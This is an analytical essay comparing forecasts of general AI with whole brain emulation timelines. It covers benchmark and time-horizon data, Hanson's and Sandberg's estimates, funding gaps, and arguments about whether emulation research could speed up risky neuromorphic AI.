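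Coding provides a closer comparison because one company has published figures for both a specialist model and the model it came from. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model that the company made by further training Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, was given the same tests. The results for FrontierCode 2.0 come from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published seven weeks after *Introducing SWE-2*.

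| Coding test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 57.9% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | 23.9% | 42.8% |

Specialising added 4.5 to 6.2 points on every test. On the first three, this brought SWE-2 close to the general model or past it, but on the two harder tests it was 19 and 31 points behind. Specialisation did not cause SWE-2 to fall further behind, since Kimi K3 fell behind by just as much between the two versions of FrontierCode. Starting from a stronger general model would apparently have helped far more than the extra coding practice did. The comparison is imperfect because Kimi K3 had already had a lot of training in coding.

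The specialist's main advantage was price. It came within a few points of GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 1.1 at a quarter of the cost, which is a good reason to build a specialist.

These results favour the by-product account, but the term "by-product" no longer quite fits, because developers do train for particular tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which is easiest where a computer can check the answer. Still, developers train one network on many such tasks, and the skills can support one another.

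General models can also write their own specialist tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In one maze game with guards and patrols, GPT-6 Astra was able to run code. It wrote a program to find routes, then others to deal with combat and predict where the patrols would go. This looks much like the modules account, except that the general ability came first and produced the modules.

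In the main tests, which did not allow such programs, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry only its own written notes from one step to the next. With OpenAI's software for preserving its hidden reasoning, it scored up to 99.9%. It also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The human results came from about 500 members of the public. The same model can gain 37 points from different surrounding software, so a score measures the whole system, not only the network. ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

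### Measuring progress in hours

Test scores are hard to compare over time. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often become too easy within two years of release. Even a test that lasts may show only which of two models is better, not by how much. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, points out that a small gain in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

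METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tries to avoid this by measuring the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. If t is the time a person needs and p is the model's chance of success, the method fits a curve of the form

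p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for the horizon at any other success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For 80% success, the part in the first brackets is ¼. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. If β is ½, the 80% horizon is 45 minutes. These horizons measure how long the tasks take a human, and the model may finish much sooner.

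GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (emptysqua.re) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes and OpenAI's o3 nearly two hours, both in 2025, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. Growth then seems to have sped up. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast had been much too cautious.

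Going from 50 minutes to 12 hours in about a year is a fourteenfold increase, or a doubling roughly every three months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with a doubling time anywhere from two to four and a half months. METR had too few long tasks to narrow that range. The suite described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of those 31.

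Two reanalyses help show which parts of the trend to trust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. An increase in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

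METR updated its measurements in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this progress is also becoming harder to track. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. Also in November, METR (2026) published its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. It considered the model a substantial advance on verifiable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

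### Good at some things and poor at others

METR included two of the judgment tasks because they resemble parts of AI research. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results are from Newsroom America, and they are surprising given the proofs of open mathematical problems. Models probably do better on proofs because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can often check it, while only an expert can tell whether a proposed test would be worth running.

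Cognition found a similar gap within programming. Many coding tests specify everything, such as a Terminal-Bench 4 task that states exactly which functions a program must have and requires it to run at least 5,000 times faster than an existing one. FrontierCode 2.0 leaves more for the model to work out. For instance, if the prompt mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists elsewhere, a good programmer would fix both. Maintainers of public software projects spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote the criteria for deciding whether a solution is good enough to join their own code. The best model in October, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

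The best evidence about everyday work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports some of the main figures. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Results also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. That code is fairly easy to test, so whether answers can be checked automatically doesn't explain all of the variation.

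METR's curve allows a rough comparison between these figures and the time horizons. If 3 hours represents the shorter band and 6 hours the longer, the October rates imply a 50% horizon of a little over 2 hours and an 80% horizon of around 17 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It compares OpenAI's internal data with an extrapolation from METR's results, which would put the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours by September. Naam's central estimate for OpenAI is 1/133 of that, or about 12 minutes.

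Naam is right that real work is much messier than most tests, but a factor of 133 probably exaggerates the difference. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a measurement of any model. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks may have been impossible. If more than one in five were, no agent could reach 80% at any length. Researchers may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress, or learn not to give them work they do badly, which would overstate it. OpenAI warns that the change since March does not measure improved ability alone.

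Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, in an earlier OpenAI analysis, a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, although two of the six had the highest scores on its index of general capability.

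### What "task-specific" can still predict

Some real products are still task-specific AI, such as AlphaFold. There will be others for tasks where the data are unusual, the answers are easy to score, or a cheap specialized system is good enough. Forecasters can reasonably ask when such a system will exist for a particular task.

The label "task-specific" is much less useful for forecasting general AI. Someone who counted specialist systems in 2020, expecting general AI to arrive once they covered enough tasks, would have missed that the same few models were improving at coding, mathematics and unfamiliar puzzle games together. Most of the useful labels now describe tasks rather than systems: how long a task takes a person, whether a computer can check the result, and how much the instructions leave unsaid. A general model can be superhuman on one task and useless on the next, so knowing that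 it is general is little help in predicting its performance on either.

This also makes "human-level" a less definite milestone for AI than for a faithful emulation, which would start with roughly the original person's abilities. General models surpass humans on different tasks at different times, so a forecaster has to decide how many tasks, and which ones, are enough to call a model human-level.

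## Which comes first

If task-specific AI only has to beat people at one job, it has existed for years, in chess engines and AlphaFold. Whether emulation or general AI will come first is still open, and forecasters' answers depend on what they count as achieving each.

### What counts as arrival

A generic human emulation would probably come before a person emulation, which also needs a particular individual's memories and character. Economists care about a third milestone, when emulations become affordable. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Robin Hanson says the "age of em" (his word for an emulation) begins when emulations are cheap enough to displace humans in almost all jobs.

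Forecasters of AI use more milestones, which differ in how much of human work they cover:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.
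- **High-level machine intelligence:** unaided machines outperform humans at every task.
- **Full automation of labour:** machines are not only able to do all jobs, but businesses have put them to work.

### Hanson's case for emulation

The best-known argument that emulation would win began at an AI conference in 2012. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that research on probability in AI had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeably speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he put the same question to researchers he met elsewhere, including these:

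| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | Not given |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
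| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language processing | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years |

A field that covers 10% of the distance to human level in 20 years has 180 years left at that rate. At 5%, it has 380 years left. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe many centuries. He expected the three technologies that emulation needs (cheap computers, detailed scans and models of each type of brain cell) to be good enough within roughly a century. *The Age of Em* therefore assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive.

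The argument has five premises:

1. Experienced researchers can judge what share of the distance their subfield has covered.
2. The researchers Hanson asked were typical.
3. Progress will continue at the same rate.
4. Human-level AI will arrive when the typical subfield reaches human level.
5. Emulation will be possible within about a century.

The second premise was the first to face contrary evidence. In 2016, machine-learning researchers answered nearly the same question as Hanson's in a larger survey, and AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated both sets of answers in the same way. Hanson's sample implied a median wait of 372 years from 2020 for human-level AI, while the larger survey implied 36. Hanson suggested that the results differed because he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. Answers from more experienced respondents to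 the 2016 survey did imply a longer wait, at 142 years for the eight with at least 20 years in their field and 24 for those with under ten.

Veterans may be better judges of how much work remains. But if progress had recently sped up, their answers would also average in many slow years that newcomers never saw. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that their subfield was accelerating, and so did all three of Hanson's respondents from mid-2015 onwards who commented on the pace.

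The conclusion depends most on the third premise. A field that has covered 10% of the distance to its goal in 20 years has averaged half a percentage point a year. At that pace, the rest would take 180 years. If the pace instead doubled every five years, the rest would take about 24. The five-year doubling is only an illustration, but it shows how a modest-looking acceleration can shorten the forecast by about 150 years.

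The extrapolation has failed most clearly in language processing. Cardie's answer implied human-level performance in about 2093 and Kautz's in about 2196, but by 2026 language models could do most of what the field was trying to do in 2013. General models also advanced in many subfields at once, which undermined the fourth premise. Robotics may still fit Hanson's account better.

The premise about emulation has held up best, because nothing learned since 2012 rules it out. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, lists evidence that could change Hanson's mind about AI, such as a single large innovation that greatly improved a system's performance. Whether language models qualify is arguable, because much of their improvement came gradually from more data and computing. Most researchers now expect other kinds of cheap general AI to come before emulations, but according to AISafety.info's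 *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, Hanson still believed the opposite in 2024.

### When emulation might arrive

People often quote 2064 as the expected date for emulation. It comes from a simple computer model that Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, built by turning his own guesses into probability distributions and drawing from them 100,000 times. In each run,

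arrival = the latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date).

The hardware date is when a project with between $1 million and $1 billion to spend on computing could afford to emulate a brain in real time. The level of detail required varies from run to run, with the electrical behaviour of cells at the centre of the range. In each run, serious research on scanning starts within 30 years and succeeds about ten years later. The neuroscience date, when people can turn a scan into a working model, has a much wider spread because Sandberg considered it the hardest to estimate.

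Of the successful runs, only 2.4% reached emulation before 2040, a quarter before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. These figures assume that emulation arrives at all, but in 20% of runs the hardware never became good enough. Counting those failures, the chance of emulation by 2064 falls from 50% to 40%, before allowing for the possibility that it is infeasible for some other reason. Writers often leave out this assumption. For example, Mandelbaum (2022) describes Sandberg in *Everything and More* as 50% confident that emulation will exist by 2064.

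The date also depends heavily on how computing improves. With a different set of historical data, the median was 2059, but 51% of runs never succeeded. With a plain exponential curve instead of one that speeds up and levels off, the median was 2115. Sandberg advises taking the predictions with "a great deal of salt". The later dates become more likely if modellers have to copy the brain's chemistry as well as its wiring, as Mandelbaum suspects they might. In Sandberg's model, emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs much more detail than individual proteins.

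Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of Sandberg's simulation runs, but measuring the brain is now the bigger worry. Schons estimates that about 20,000 graphics processors could run a model the size of a human brain, using the simplest simulated neurons, though moving data between the processors would slow it down. If researchers first build an accurate model of a brain with under a million neurons, which Schons thinks possible in three to eight years, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion. The first human emulation would then come by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars.

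Schons says a human emulation could cost ten times as much as estimated and take another 20 to 50 years, which would push the date to the late 2060s or even the late 2090s. The budget already assumes cheaper equipment, because Schons estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices. The forecast is for a generic brain, since researchers will have to combine data from many individuals, and Schons gives no date for emulating a specific person.

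Much earlier dates have held up poorly. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk in which Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human within five years and scanning every synapse in one year for less than $100 million. A one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes, even if each were 56 times faster than LICONN's, and $100 million would allow about $6,000 for each. More than three years after the talk, nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain.

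An affordable emulation might follow soon after the first one. At about $2 an hour each, 20,000 processors cost $40,000 an hour, or 200 times as much as a professional who charges $200. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says the cost of buying computing power has fallen by around 30% a year over the last decade. At that rate, the 200-fold gap would close in 15 years, by about 2041, before Schons expects the first human emulation. Simulating neurons in more detail would push the date back, as would a lasting shortage of chips; the rental price of one older chip has risen by half since December 2025. In Sandberg's model, too, when neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, computers are often already powerful enough to run many copies at once.

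### When general AI might arrive

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

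The biggest reason Lifland and colleagues changed their minds was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They take this to mean that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They then tried several simple extrapolations, which gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, gave a median of February 2027.

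Most of these methods rely on the same few months of data from one company. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3x or as high as 3x. It published quickly and says there may be modelling errors, though it doubts they would change the main conclusion. Timeline forecasts also change a lot. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

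The group's earlier predictions offer a partial check on its forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. An error of that size has very little effect on the comparison with emulation, though it matters a great deal to anyone preparing for advanced AI.

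Sarma and colleagues gave a more cautious picture in early 2026. Prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers was conducted in 2023, before most of the progress in AI agents. Its median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Its median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Rewording a question in such surveys can move the answer by ten to 15 years.

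Recent progress in coding also doesn't necessarily mean progress in everything. Wiblin points out that writing software is only part of AI research, and a shrinking part of what the companies' staff do as AI takes it over, so the messier parts could lag by many years. He also reports a METR rule of thumb that, of the tasks models complete half the time on average, they always succeed at about a third, sometimes succeed at another third and never succeed at the rest. More attempts can help with the middle third, but a company that dismissed its staff would be unable to complete the last third.

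### A limit on the chance that emulation comes first

It is tempting to estimate emulation's chances by treating the two dates as independent, but they are not, since AI can speed up brain research and brain research can inspire AI. A simple bound avoids the problem. Let E be the year of the first human emulation and G the year of the first general AI. For any year T,

P(E before G) ≤ P(E before T) + P(G after T).

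To see why, suppose emulation comes first. If it does not arrive before T, then general AI, which comes later, must arrive after T. So at least one of the two events on the right must happen, and the chance of that is never more than the sum of their chances.

The chances of emulation in the table below come from Sandberg's model. The chances of general AI are illustrative, with one set for someone who expects it soon and another for someone whose forecast is closer to the 2023 survey's.

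| T | Emulation before T | General AI after T, expected soon | Bound | General AI after T, expected late | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2.4% | 10% | 12.4% | 60% | 62.4% |
| 2053 | 25% | 5% | 30% | 45% | 70% |

The bound holds for every T, so each person can use the T that gives the lowest figure. Someone who expects general AI soon should give emulation at most about a 12% chance of coming first. For someone who expects general AI late, the limit is 62%, which does little to show which will come first.

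The choice of milestones can change the result. A person emulation would arrive later than a generic one, which lowers the bound. If G stands for the full automation of labour, which has a median date of 2116, the bound is useless, and emulation could easily come first. But cheap emulations could do almost any job, so their arrival might bring that date forward.

The true chance is probably well below the bound. If a human emulation is built before 2040, very capable AI will most likely have helped build it, and in many such cases general AI would already exist.

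### How far AI can speed up emulation

AI has already made tracing neurons much faster, and it could eventually do nearly all the work that happens on a computer. Schons expects extraordinary acceleration in some places but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Chemistry and physics limit the speed of much of the work on tissue, and a lot of the skill comes from years of hands-on training. Under the Wellcome Trust's plan for a mouse brain map, imaging would still take about five years even if AI did all the tracing and proofreading instantly.

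More microscopes would shorten that, so it is worth asking how quickly emulation could follow if a general AI existed and money were no obstacle. Some steps would still have to happen in order. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can use them to study the update rules. The team would then have to test the whole process on at least one mouse, because it could scan each human brain only once. A rough schedule looks like this:

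| Step | Fast case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Growing neurons for experiments | 1 month | 3 months |
| Scanning, modelling and testing mice | 2 months, one round | 4 months, two rounds |
| Preparing the human brain tissue | 1 month | 1 month |
| Scanning it | 3 months, 64,000 microscopes | 12 months, 16,000 microscopes |
| Total | 7 months | 20 months |

Manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so AI-run factories would have to build most of the microscopes needed while the earlier steps were under way. The schedule also leaves no time to find faults that emerge slowly in the emulation. If the emulation runs at human speed, testing whether it learns normally over six months takes six months. A reasonable guess is therefore that emulation would come a year or more after general AI, since doing it in seven months would require almost everything to work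 the first time.

This schedule is far faster than the decades Schons has in mind, but it assumes that AI can run the research and that somebody gives it an industry's resources. Schons describes a small scientific field that uses AI as a tool. In both cases, the physical work limits the pace. If general AI arrives in the 2030s, it could therefore bring emulation forward to the same decade, but the AI would still have come first.

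### Money and people

AI also has far more funding. Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending for 2026 at about $600 billion. Funding aimed specifically at brain emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, less than one ten-thousandth as much. Schons thinks an industrial effort to emulate an insect or a young fish would cost about $100 million, which is what the AI industry spends on capital in about an hour and a half.

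Only a few hundred researchers worldwide work on brain emulation, according to Schons. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a single statement this year about managing the speed of AI development.

The gap is likely to widen because revenue from AI funds some of its growth. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026, and Wiblin expects such growth to keep attracting investors. An incomplete emulation would not bring in comparable revenue. At the Foresight workshop, Jacob Cannell argued that even a finished one would make economic sense only if it cost no more than general AI. Governments or donors could still fund emulation for other reasons, and they could afford tens of billions of dollars. Extra money would quickly add microscopes and staff, but it would do less to speed up experiments that must be done in sequence.

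### Emulation as a hedge

The best argument for spending more now may be that the AI forecasts could be wrong. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from the argument of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that general AI will arrive "this decade or bust". Aschenbrenner expected AI's effective computing power to grow more than ten-billionfold during the 2020s through larger budgets, specialised chips and better algorithms. Much of that growth can happen only once. A company can raise its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 billion, but the world economy is not big enough for it to repeat that increase. If general AI has not arrived by the early 2030s, progress should become much slower.

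Koene concentrates on the possibility that scaling stops being worth its cost. Developers would then need new ideas, and some of those may have to come from the brain. He favours emulation over neuroscience in general because he thinks intelligence depends on how different algorithms in different regions work together, which studying one region at a time would miss. Copying real circuits would also let researchers follow a single thought from beginning to end and check what causes what.

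The spending half of the argument still looks right, because budgets cannot grow a thousandfold again from this year's $600 billion. But the evidence since 2024 has mostly favoured "this decade" over "bust", and the case for a hedge weakens as that continues. There is still a case for one, because models do poorly on tasks that need judgment and nobody knows whether more scaling will fix that. The hedge is also cheap at the scale of Schons's first project, and it has to start early because a field that began in the 2030s would still have decades of work ahead of it.

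Koene, though, mainly promises insight that helps people build AI, and that insight could be useful long before anyone finished an emulation. AISafety.info gives the analogy that someone who had nearly built a mechanical bird in 1900 could have used what they learned to build a much simpler fixed-wing machine. Brain research is therefore a better hedge against never getting general AI than against getting it before emulation. Emulation would come first only if AI stalled or governments held it back, and if the research also reached a complete copy of the brain without first revealing an easier design.

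## Whether brain research speeds up dangerous AI

Research meant to make AI safer by emulating brains may help somebody else build a different kind of AI first. Nick Bostrom called this problem "technology coupling" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Two technologies are coupled if developing one tends to bring about the other, because the other is either a necessary step or an obvious next application. Emulation and neuromorphic AI are coupled because both need powerful computers and a great deal of neuroscience. Neuromorphic AI probably needs less of each, so money meant for emulation could produce neuromorphic AI sooner.

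### The J-shaped curve

Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI the most dangerous of the three main routes to general AI, and Eth agrees. They expect it to be messier than AI designed from scratch, and therefore harder to align with any chosen values. An emulation would be messier still, but it would inherit whatever compassion and other restraints the original person had. Neuromorphic AI might use the brain's methods of learning and planning without whatever makes most people care about one another. Bostrom concludes that even someone who thinks emulation is the safest route might do better to promote AI built from scratch, because a push for emulation could produce neuromorphic AI instead.

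Eth plots expected safety against similarity to the human brain and gets a curve shaped like a J. Two effects produce it. As systems become more brain-like they get messier, which steadily lowers safety. They also gain human values, but hardly at all until the resemblance is very close. Eth gives no formula, but one with invented numbers shows the shape:

S(x) = a − x + 2x⁴.

Here x is the extent to which an AI is copied from a brain, from 0 (nothing copied) to 1 (a full emulation), and a is the safety of AI built from scratch. Safety is lowest at x = 0.5 and returns to a only when x reaches about 0.79. On these numbers, a project that stopped three quarters of the way to an emulation would produce something less safe than AI built from scratch.

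The left end of the curve is out of date. Eth described AI built from scratch as algorithms that programmers conceive, but today's leading models are enormous networks shaped by training, and their makers cannot read a model's goals from its code. Such a model may be no easier to understand than a neuromorphic one. If so, the curve should start lower and fall less, and replacing AI built from scratch with neuromorphic AI would do less harm than Bostrom feared. Brain research could still do harm by making general AI of any kind arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

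### Details and concepts

Eth replies to Bostrom that some tools help emulation much more than they help neuromorphic AI. Emulating a brain requires details, such as what each type of synapse does, whereas building neuromorphic AI requires concepts. Developers of neuromorphic AI who don't know how the brain does something can substitute any algorithm that does the same job. A tool that supplies many details should therefore help emulation more.

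Eth has in mind nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to measure what happens inside a living synapse, with large numbers of them working in parallel. Nobody had built such a system when Eth wrote, and existing instruments can't take these measurements. Sandberg and Bostrom thought modellers could combine scans of dead brains with experiments on cells in a dish. Eth doubts this, because cells in a dish can behave quite differently from cells in a brain.

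Eth admits that probes would also help neuromorphic AI catch up with AI built from scratch, but expects this to matter less than helping emulation catch up with neuromorphic AI. Emulation and neuromorphic AI have so much in common that they would probably arrive close together, while AI built from scratch could come much earlier or later than both. If neuromorphic AI were due two years before emulation, and probes let emulation gain three years on it, emulation would come first. If AI built from scratch were due 20 years before either, a gain of three years on it would not change the order.

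The reply also has limited force in 2026 because the probes in that example don't exist yet. If general AI built from scratch is only a few years away, as many forecasters now think, they will not change which kind comes first. The line between details and concepts is also less clear than Eth's argument requires. A probe that recorded how synapses change while an animal learns would supply the update rules for an emulation, but the same recordings would also be the best evidence yet for a theory of learning. The distinction suits wiring maps better, since they contain a huge amount of detail and explain very little.

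Eth would rather speed up protective technology than slow down risky technology. Fewer people work on the protective kind, so each additional person makes more difference there. Calls to slow neuroscience could also provoke a backlash or persuade only the careful researchers to leave.

### The danger of partial success

Critics of emulation research have developed a broader argument, which does not require neuromorphic AI to be worse than other AI. They agree that a complete, faithful human emulation would be very valuable. They object to what researchers would produce on the way there, and think that solving anything from 5% to 95% of the problem would probably do harm. The argument has four premises:

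1. Nobody can build a whole brain emulation without first being able to build partial ones.
2. Some partial emulations would give computers useful abilities that AI does not yet have.
3. AI developers would get hold of those abilities.
4. Most projects that make serious progress will still fall short of a complete emulation.

If all four are true, a typical emulation project is more likely to speed up dangerous AI than to produce an emulated person who could help control it.

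The first premise is sound, partly because "partial emulation" is a broad term that includes an accurate long-term model of a single neuron and the knowledge needed to make one. Some parts of the problem are also much harder than others, so results will come piece by piece.

A brain emulation project could in theory avoid speeding up dangerous AI by copying every atom without understanding how the brain works, because it would produce nothing useful until it produced a whole mind. In practice, any project has to test its models on small pieces of brain, and a machine that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex.

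The case for the second premise is that emulation would be much less useful for safety if an emulated person could do nothing important that AI can't. But if an emulated person could do such a thing, somebody must have got that ability into a computer, probably some time before the copy was complete enough to have the person's values as well. For example, an emulated mouse would be harmless, but another team could enlarge its cortex many times over and train it as companies train ordinary networks. The result might learn as well as a brain does but not care about anyone.

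This premise is the weakest, because much depends on which abilities come early. A copy without the slower kinds of plasticity might behave like a person for half a minute, but it could not learn anything lasting. The critics think it would be about as useful as a language model, and language models already exist. The dangerous part is the brain's way of learning, and no connectome-based model of a worm or fly has reproduced it. These models are partial emulations by any definition, and AI developers have so far had little use for them. The premise would be much stronger if somebody found plasticity rules that worked in a large model. It gets weaker as AI improves, because fewer human abilities are left to copy from a brain.

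Leaks are plausible because scientists publish their work and change jobs, and just knowing that a method works helps others find it. A secret project would need many specialists to work for many years, cut off from colleagues elsewhere who were solving the same problems.

At least one company, Flourish, would also welcome the results. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded it in 2025. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $2.5 billion and that Bezos contributed about a fifth of the round. Flourish estimates that a server's graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information, and it wants to cut that energy use more than tenfold with brain-inspired AI.

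Flourish plans to equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, groups of neurons that seem to be key to processing information. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, and before that hopes to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices. Flourish is a good example of the neuromorphic route that worried Bostrom, since it studies the brain without trying to emulate anyone. It also complicates the case against emulation research. Critics of that research accept that if Flourish discovered the brain's learning methods first, an emulation project would reveal much less that was new.

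The fourth premise fits forecasts that emulation will take decades and cost tens of billions of dollars. A project could easily run out of money after learning how part of the cortex works but before copying a person.

Some supporters of emulation reply that leaks hardly matter, because AI companies are making rapid progress without help from neuroscience. That is a good reply while the progress continues, but a weaker one if governments halt AI development. Governments could find and stop large training runs much more easily than new ideas, which brain research would keep supplying. So the spillover argument is strongest during a pause, which is also when emulation would have the best chance of catching up.

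### Mapping the circuits behind human drives

Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, shares some of these fears. He hopes people will reverse-engineer the cortex later rather than sooner, and he expects anyone trying to emulate a brain would understand it before they succeeded. But he thinks mapping the brain's wiring would do more good than harm because of what it could reveal outside the cortex.

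Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns, mainly the cortex, and a "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Steering Subsystem contains the innate drives, such as hunger, fear and the desire for company. Its counterpart in reinforcement learning is the reward function, which scores what an AI does and so determines which behavior training strengthens.

Nobody can build a general AI without a good learning algorithm, so companies will keep looking for one whatever neuroscientists do. But they can build a general AI without knowing which reward function would make it kind, so that problem could easily remain unsolved. If researchers knew how the human brain produces compassion or guilt, they might be able to design rewards with a similar effect. A short review of *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* argues similarly that wiring maps should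 help researchers understand the brain's motivation system more than its learning algorithms, and so should help alignment more than capability.

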